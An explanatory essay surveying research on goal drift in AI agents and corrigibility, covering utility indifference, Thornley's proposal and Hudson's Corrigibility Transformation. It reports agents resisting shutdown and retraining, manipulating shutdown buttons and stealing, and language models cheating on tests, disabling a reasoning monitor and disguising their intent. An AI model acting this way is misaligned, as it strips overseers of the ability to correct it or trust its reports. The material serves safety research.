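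Each newer model then took over a portfolio after GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, mostly continued the drift. Models that reason before answering did better, but some identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first followed a temporary goal for 32 steps, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. The others usually invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks.

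Menon and colleagues also changed the assigned goal itself after a model had spent 15 steps maximising profits. They edited the original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions instead, without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, though the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The two that kept pursuing profits may not have noticed the edit, or may have given more weight to their own earlier behaviour, so this isn't clear evidence that they were protecting a goal.

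A model's obedience to its instructions didn't reliably predict whether it would drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the assigned goal, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the assigned goal in every run. Qwen3-235B did next best, despite having drifted in several other tests, while the Gemini models did very badly, although they had resisted drift better elsewhere. Taking over from another model also had a different effect in a simulated emergency room, where models had to rank patients, than in the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues used only five runs for each emergency-room test and call the evidence preliminary.

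Other researchers have studied coding, which is closer to how people use these systems. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents had to add features to software while respecting a constraint in their instructions. The paper links drift to the agent's own values, pressure against the constraint and how much earlier work was in the record. *ContextEcho* (2026) took snapshots of 57 long coding sessions that people had agreed to share, then questioned models as if they were at that point in the session. Even frontier models could drift from their usual assistant manner. A change of manner is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than a change of objective, because a tired programmer may answer more curtly and still want the program to work.

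In all these trading and coding studies, people assigned the goals or roles in text. Preferences from training may behave differently, and Arike and colleagues note that some language models have tried to prevent changes to their values, though no one told them to.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can finish comes from the research organisation METR, which times skilled people on a range of software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A few months later, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported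 roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper edge of what METR's tasks can measure.

These figures are very uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and there weren't enough harder ones to find its limit. The figures also depend heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a test a model can pass while failing half the time is little evidence of reliable performance, or of performance outside software.

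The tasks are also neater than most work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that, as METR itself acknowledges, a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of limited resources or punish mistakes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work, and that forecasts based on METR's chart are too high.

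Even with these limits, the trend makes it hard to argue that language models can't keep to an objective for long. A model that finishes a 12-hour programming task shows the kind of behaviour that Soares calls wanting. The trend also counts against reading *The Hot Mess of AI* as evidence that models lose track of their aims as they improve, because they now succeed at tasks that earlier models would have failed, though their remaining failures on long tasks may follow no consistent pattern.

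A model can succeed at METR's tasks without keeping its objective after each task ends. It receives a written goal at the start, and may get an unrelated one in its next conversation, which it will pursue just as well. Lee points out that METR's tasks fix the goals in advance, whereas in real workplaces they can change as people work on a project. A model with a horizon of 16 hours could therefore have lasting preferences of its own, or none that extend beyond the current task. To find out which, researchers would have to give it a chance during one task to influence what it does in the next, like the switch that the operators offered the factory agent.

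## Is an agent with unstable preferences easier to correct?

A model that takes each task as it comes doesn't resist when its operators change the task, but other agents whose goals keep changing may still resist having people change them. We can test this with the factory agents. It is again the morning of an odd day, with ten days of production left, but this time the operators want to install a new objective tonight so that the factory makes product C from tomorrow.

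| Agent | What it wants this morning | What the change would cost it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and corrigible | A every day, but above all to obey authorised requests | 900 units of A, which matter less to it than obeying | Accepts |
| Stable and non-corrigible | A every day | 900 of the 1,000 units of A it expects | Resists |
| Unstable, resisting correction at each moment | A every day, though tomorrow it will want B every day | 400 of the 500 units of A it expects | Resists |
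| Unstable and indifferent to change | A today, and nothing on other days | Nothing | Does nothing |

The first agent, like the paperclip agent that valued obedience highly, defers without any change in its preferences. Thorstad gives an everyday example in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. His dog wants to eat something it has found on a walk, but once he tells it to drop it, the dog prefers to do so.

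If an agent resists correction at every moment, its operators gain nothing by waiting for its preferences to change. Tomorrow it will want B instead, and it will resist correction in order to get B.

The indifferent agent lets the operators make whatever changes they like, provided they wait until the evening. An immediate change in the morning would stop it from making that day's 100 units. It also isn't corrigible as Soares and colleagues define the term, because it has no reason to tell anyone if the operators' control panel breaks, and it will weld the panel shut if doing so yields one extra unit of A that day.

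### What instability does to resistance

Unstable preferences can weaken an agent's reasons to resist. With a fixed goal, the paperclip agent expected 35 clips from a 20-day attempt to block its operators, and none from giving in. If it instead has a 5% chance each day of permanently losing interest in paperclips, resisting is worth only about 3.3 clips.

The agent still resists, since 3.3 is more than 0. But its operators could get it to cooperate by promising to make 4 clips for it, whereas the agent with a fixed goal would cooperate only if promised more than 35. In this limited sense, an agent that expects to change is easier to correct.

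Some of the difference disappears if the same protection stops both the operators and the drift. For example, the agent might lock the part of its memory that holds its goal. It could still lose interest during the 20 days of work, but not afterwards, so the attempt would be worth about 12.5 clips. Wanting to lock in its goal against drift therefore gives an unstable agent a further reason to shut its operators out.

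### Why drift is not correction

When operators correct an agent, they choose its new objective and when the change happens. They don't control either of these when the objective drifts on its own. Suppose an agent's objective has a 5% chance of changing at each step, and the new one is drawn at random from 1,000 others. Operators who want one particular objective would wait 20,000 steps for it on average, and the agent would then keep it for an average of 20 steps. They could install it themselves, but the agent would probably lose it within 14 steps.

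Hudson (2026) builds this difference into a formal definition in *Corrigibility Transformation*. The definition covers only updates that people send through designated channels. Roughly, a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if such updates couldn't change the goal. An agent that disables a shutdown button fails this test, because it would have left the button alone if a press couldn't affect its goal. The definition doesn't depend on how often the goal changes for other reasons.

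A willingness to defer is a preference, so it can drift too. An agent with a 1% chance of losing this willingness each month has a 45% chance of losing it within five years. If the operators run a monthly check that catches and repairs nine lapses out of ten, the chance of an unrepaired lapse over the five years falls to about 6%. But the check may catch fewer lapses than this, because an agent that no longer wants to defer may hide it.

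An AI whose preferences drift away from deferring to people may also drift back too late. In a forum debate about corrigibility, one participant pointed out that people might not survive a period in which a powerful AI didn't defer to them. An AI that judged the future by its new goals would also try to prevent its own return to deference.

### Agents that can be persuaded

Nostalgebraist had a different reason for preferring agents without a fixed top-level goal. In a sequel to the original question about AGI, nostalgebraist called agents with such a goal "wrapper-minds" and described them as the common enemy of all other agents. A powerful, unrestrained optimiser will push the world to whatever extreme its goal ranks highest. Even people who share most of its preferences could suffer badly because of the few they don't share.

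Human values can grow with knowledge. In nostalgebraist's example, a child who loves spaceships at eight becomes an eighteen-year-old who loves astronautical engineering, and at thirty prefers research in theoretical physics. A wrapper-mind might realise that its goal was as naive as an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship, but would still pursue it. An AGI without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open to argument, as nostalgebraist is, which might make it easier to align. Nostalgebraist described the essay as more poetic than argumentative, and accepted that it would still be pretty bad for people if such AGIs became the dominant species.

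But an agent can be open to persuasion and still refuse to let anyone rewrite it. To correct a persuadable AGI, its operators would have to win an argument with it, and it might be a much better debater than they are. Other people could also try to persuade it.

One commenter agreed that humans aren't wrapper-minds and that human-like AGIs probably wouldn't be either, but thought this offered little protection. Such AGIs could still build wrapper-minds, or turn into them, because a wrapper-mind would be the most efficient way to get what they want. If the AGIs weren't aligned with human values, their wrapper-minds wouldn't be either. The commenter saw the crux as whether unaligned AGIs would inevitably do this. They might never do so, but then they would use most of the universe's resources badly.

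Another commenter, who favoured shard theory, doubted that wrapper-minds are the best at achieving goals and thought they were extremely unlikely to come into existence. They also questioned whether human values change as much as nostalgebraist suggested. A parent may say that they love their child unconditionally, then realise that they wouldn't love the child if a machine gave the child Napoleon's mind. According to the commenter, the parent's love hasn't changed, and the parent has only described more accurately when it applies. If much of human flexibility is like this, it is weaker evidence that people have unstable preferences, and weaker still that instability makes them easier to correct.

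### Is corrigibility a broad basin?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's deference would survive other changes in the agent. Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, argued that a sufficiently corrigible agent would tend to become more corrigible over time. He had in mind an act-based agent, which does what its overseer would prefer in the short term. Such an agent switches off when its overseer presses the button because the overseer would prefer it to.

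Christiano thought that Omohundro's argument for goal preservation generally wouldn't apply to such agents, because overseers have preferences about whether an agent protects its utility function. Omohundro had treated an agent's preferences about its own utility function as a rare exception, but Christiano expected them to be typical of powerful AI.

An act-based agent may misunderstand its overseer in many ways and still know that the overseer would want it to correct its misunderstandings. When it builds a successor, it tries to give the successor the overseer's preferences rather than its own mistaken version of them. Christiano therefore compared corrigibility to a broad basin of attraction, in which agents that start from many different places move towards the same point. He expected the agent to manage any drift too small to disrupt its corrigibility.

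The argument doesn't cover an agent that defers only because deference serves its own long-term values. If those values differ slightly from the overseer's, the agent and overseer can become adversaries. Christiano also acknowledged that his argument was informal, that some small changes could still take an agent out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations.

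A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the width of the basin matters. Suppose each new version of an agent repairs a fifth of the error it inherits in its understanding of deference, and drift then adds 0.05. Starting from zero, the error rises towards 0.25 but never exceeds it. If agents keep making repairs until their error reaches 0.3, the repairs can continue forever. If the threshold is 0.2 instead, the eighth version will be past it, repairs will stop, and the error will grow without limit.

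Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, doubted that an agent would reliably notice and repair such errors. A system that learns to predict improves steadily because every wrong prediction leads to a correction. Nobody has a comparable measure of corrigibility, which depends partly on motives, so a corrigible agent and a deceptive one can take the same actions and get the same score in training. The agent would therefore have to monitor itself as it learned and changed. Some changes might escape its notice, weaken its monitoring, or alter its idea of corrigibility.

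Byrnes tells a story about an AI that wants to do whatever its supervisor wants. It reads a psychology textbook and realises how much the supervisor cares about her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too. It then worries that the supervisor might one day try to hurt the friend, and decides that it would disobey her in that case. The AI has stopped being corrigible without ever choosing to. Byrnes admits that the story is made up and that its AI is human-like, but thinks the argument for a broad basin rests on a similar story.

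Rohin Shah, who constructed the utility function for the twitching robot, replied that this problem isn't specific to corrigibility. An AI that wants to make money might decide it would work better if it enjoyed working, modify itself accordingly, and end up working for no pay. Shah usually expects goals to become more stable as agents become more intelligent, so he regards an unstable goal as a failure of capability. He compared a toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain with an adult who knows what the buttons do and avoids them.

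Byrnes answered that an AI may become intelligent enough to be dangerous before it is intelligent enough to keep its goals stable. He also doubted that wanting stable goals is enough to keep them stable, because an agent can't know how a new idea will affect its goals until it has had the idea, and by then it may not want to undo the change. He suggested that a fixed part of the system, such as a stored copy of the agent's earlier self, could check for such changes and reverse them.

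Another participant argued that an agent that is already corrigible may resist drifting away from corrigibility, which would make corrigibility a stable attractor, but that a broad basin of attraction also requires a partly corrigible agent to help people make it fully corrigible. In Byrnes's example of how this could fail, an AI wants to do whatever its supervisor wants, except cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception will almost never matter, so the AI may seem more than 99.9% corrigible, but it will work against any attempt to remove the exception.

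On either view, operators have little reason to want an agent with unstable preferences. If Shah is right, capable agents will tend to become stable, and if instability made them easier to correct, that advantage will disappear. If Byrnes is right, their goals may keep drifting, but their willingness to defer may drift too.

### Utility indifference

Designers can instead try to remove the motive to resist while keeping the agent's preferences stable. One such method is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong introduced and Soares and colleagues analysed. Suppose an agent expects 100 units of utility if nobody presses its shutdown button and 20 if somebody does. If it were sure somebody was about to press the button, it would give up almost 80 units to prevent this. The designers therefore add a bonus of 80 to the utility the agent gets after a press. It now expects 100 either way, so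 it won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

In general, the bonus is

E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

where U_N is the utility function for the agent's ordinary task and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. The agent has to calculate the bonus separately for each action it could take before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. If it wins a lottery and now expects 500 units from carrying on, the bonus must rise to 480. With the old bonus of 80, it would again have a reason to protect itself.

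The agent's combined utility function stays the same when somebody presses the shutdown button. It always rewards doing the ordinary task if nobody presses the button and shutting down if somebody does. But Soares and colleagues found that this isn't enough to make the agent corrigible.

Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop on command would lower the agent's utility by 1 unit. If they can't stop, a shutdown would be a disaster, scoring −1,000 under U_S. But the bonus would then rise to 1,100, so the agent would still expect 100 after a press. It therefore leaves out the stop command to avoid the 1-unit loss. The agent will shut itself down when told to, but it has no reason to ensure that anything it builds will do the same.

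The agent may also have a reason to cause a press. In another example from Soares and colleagues, it gets 10 units if a coin comes up heads and none if it comes up tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin comes up tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 units, so the bonus would raise the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent would therefore calculate that it gets 10 units whichever way the coin lands. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing damage after tails so that people would press it.

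Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They considered the machinery problem harder, because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. The designers would also have to define shutdown, because an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped controlling its machines at once.

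### Uncertainty about the objective

An agent may also accept shutdown because it isn't sure what it should be doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the off-switch game, in which an AI wants whatever its human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose the AI thinks a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 units to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 4 units on average, while letting the human decide is worth 7 if the human always stops a bad plan and allows a good one. If the human would make the wrong decision more than 30% of the time, the AI would do better to act without asking.

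*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of this kind of game, by adding a shutdown instruction to each possible act. The approach doesn't cover every correction operators might want to make. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent would still resist if its programmers tried to fix a mistake in the rule it uses to learn what people want. The agent is unsure what it will learn from the rule, but it doesn't doubt the rule itself.

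### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, to stop the agent from resisting shutdown. He uses "trajectory" to mean a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. In his proposal, developed in a 2025 paper, the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. It may prefer a one-year life with five paperclips to a one-year life with four, but it has no preference between any one-year life and any two-year life, however many paperclips each contains.

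Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent would choose at random, but he argues that this doesn't make it likely to resist shutdown at random. A capable agent is never completely certain how long it will last, so each of its real options gives some probability to every possible lifespan. Thornley argues that such an agent won't accept a loss merely to make one lifespan more likely than another. In one of his examples, resisting shutdown would use up resources that could have made one paperclip, so the agent wouldn't resist.

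| Choice | Clips if shut down early | Clips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown because it expects to make 1.8 clips if it resists and only 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for a short life and a long one. Allowing shutdown gives it one more clip in either case, so it allows shutdown even if it doesn't care about people or obedience.

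The agent can still plan ahead. Under some further conditions, it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. Someone who believed this about their own death would still save money but wouldn't try to live longer.

These agents might also be reckless. Thornley imagines an agent that can either earn $1 for its user legally, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it avoids early shutdown, it will earn another $100. Working legally has an expected value of about $100 and stealing about $3, but stealing yields $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it not to steal.

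The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. That may not hold if the agent blocks shutdown by accident, for example because the most convenient place to build a paperclip factory is on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all this way.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid-shaped environments, where the agents could collect coins and press buttons that delayed shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the agents learned to choose almost evenly between different lengths of life, and collected nearly as many coins as possible within each length. Thorstad objects that they would still choose almost evenly if a longer life offered far more coins, and he calls the lost performance a high "safety tax".

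Hudson also objects that Thornley's agent gives full weight to what would happen if it survived a shutdown command, even when survival is extremely unlikely. Hudson therefore thinks the proposal does not ensure corrigibility.

These agents can have stable preferences, and the proposal works only if they keep the gaps in those preferences. Thornley's answer to the money pumps removes one reason to expect the gaps to close, but it doesn't show that the gaps would remain if the preferences drifted for other reasons.

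### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson changes an agent's goal in a different way to try to avoid any loss of performance. In the example, an agent in a grid has to reach a target. Its path crosses a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables the tile. If the agent can refuse requests, it ignores them and walks straight to the target. If the designers forbid refusal, it takes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it may walk back and forth over the tile to receive more requests.

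The Corrigibility Transformation takes the agent's original goal and constructs a new one:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates, so that each action has a version that refuses them and a version that accepts them.
2. For each action, estimate how well the original goal would do if the agent took that action, refused any update, and continued to pursue the original goal.
3. Reward both versions of the action with this estimate, as soon as the agent chooses and before the action has any effect. Make the agent ignore all later rewards.
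4. Add a small bonus, δ, for the version that accepts updates.

The reward for action a in situation s is therefore

Q(s, a, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

or just the first term if it refuses them. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, the tile sends a request half the time, and δ is 0.1.

| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
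|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if it receives a request. The option to refuse without penalty matters because it makes the detour pointless. Without that option, the estimated value of going straight would be only 5, and the agent would press the button.

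Hudson's main theorem covers "basic" goals, which place no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. For every such goal, the transformed version is corrigible. Until the first update request, the agent also achieves the original goal as well as an agent that still had it would. This second result assumes that the agent's actions have the same effects whichever goal it has. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal would serve the original one better, if that goal were certain to survive updates.

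The new agent cares only about its next reward, much like the factory agent that cares only about today's output. But its goal doesn't have to change, and it can still carry out long plans because each reward includes an estimate of the action's long-term effects. It is therefore willing to accept change because of its short horizon and the bonus, even though its preferences are stable.

Hudson extends the transformation to agents that the first agent creates. The extended version lets the first agent refuse updates to its successors without penalty, but penalises it for creating any that aren't corrigible. This addresses the machinery problem that utility indifference left unsolved. But it requires a list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson doesn't fully define them.

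In one grid experiment, the agent had to disable an unauthorised source of shutdown signals while leaving an authorised one alone. Agents trained with the transformation usually did so, while agents trained with the other methods almost never did. In another experiment, an agent picked ripe and unripe fruit, and could receive an update to pick only ripe fruit. The transformation brought it closest to the intended behaviour, though large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well. However, those rewards sometimes led the agent to ignore ripe fruit next to it and look for a chance to be updated.

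Hudson also tested three language models on coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intent to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time if their goal was simply to pass, but 1% of the time if the instructions described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell from about 17% to 0.1% with the transformed goal. The models still cheated in about 92% of cases, as intended, since the transformation should change only how a model responds to correction.

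These results show only that the models could follow a description of the new goal. Hudson leaves for later experiments whether training would produce a model that has this goal. The transformation can't undo harm that an agent does before anyone requests an update, and an agent may still block updates by accident. If an action happens to block updates and the agent loses nothing by taking it, the new goal gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

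### What most goals favour

In 2021, Turner, who helped develop shard theory, and colleagues proved a result that suggests such designs are unusual. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which an agent's first move can take it into a room on the left, a room on the right, or permanent shutdown. Only the rooms give it further choices. Turner and colleagues found that, across many possible reward functions, optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown.

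In a simplified case, suppose an agent cares only about the long run and can settle permanently in any one of ten states, including shutdown. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown has the highest reward only one time in ten, so the best policy avoids it for 90% of reward functions.

The result is consistent with the designs, because none of them simply maximises a randomly chosen long-term reward. Hudson's agent ignores later rewards, Thornley's has no single ranking of all outcomes, and utility indifference adjusts the value of shutdown to match the alternative. But if random drift left one of these agents with an ordinary long-term goal instead, the agent would probably prefer to avoid shutdown.

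Drift might also lead an agent to shut itself down. If it drew a new reward function every month and could choose any of the ten states each time, it would have about a 90% chance of choosing shutdown within 22 months. Its operators would not control when this happened, and until then it would have reasons to resist them in most months.

Real training and drift probably don't pick goals this randomly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* raises this objection to a later theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the situations the agent has met. Thorstad points out that someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned something general about theft. An agent that has learned to accept correction may likewise accept it in new situations. Small changes to its goals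 may leave that habit intact, though many of them could eventually remove it, as with Gandhi's pills.
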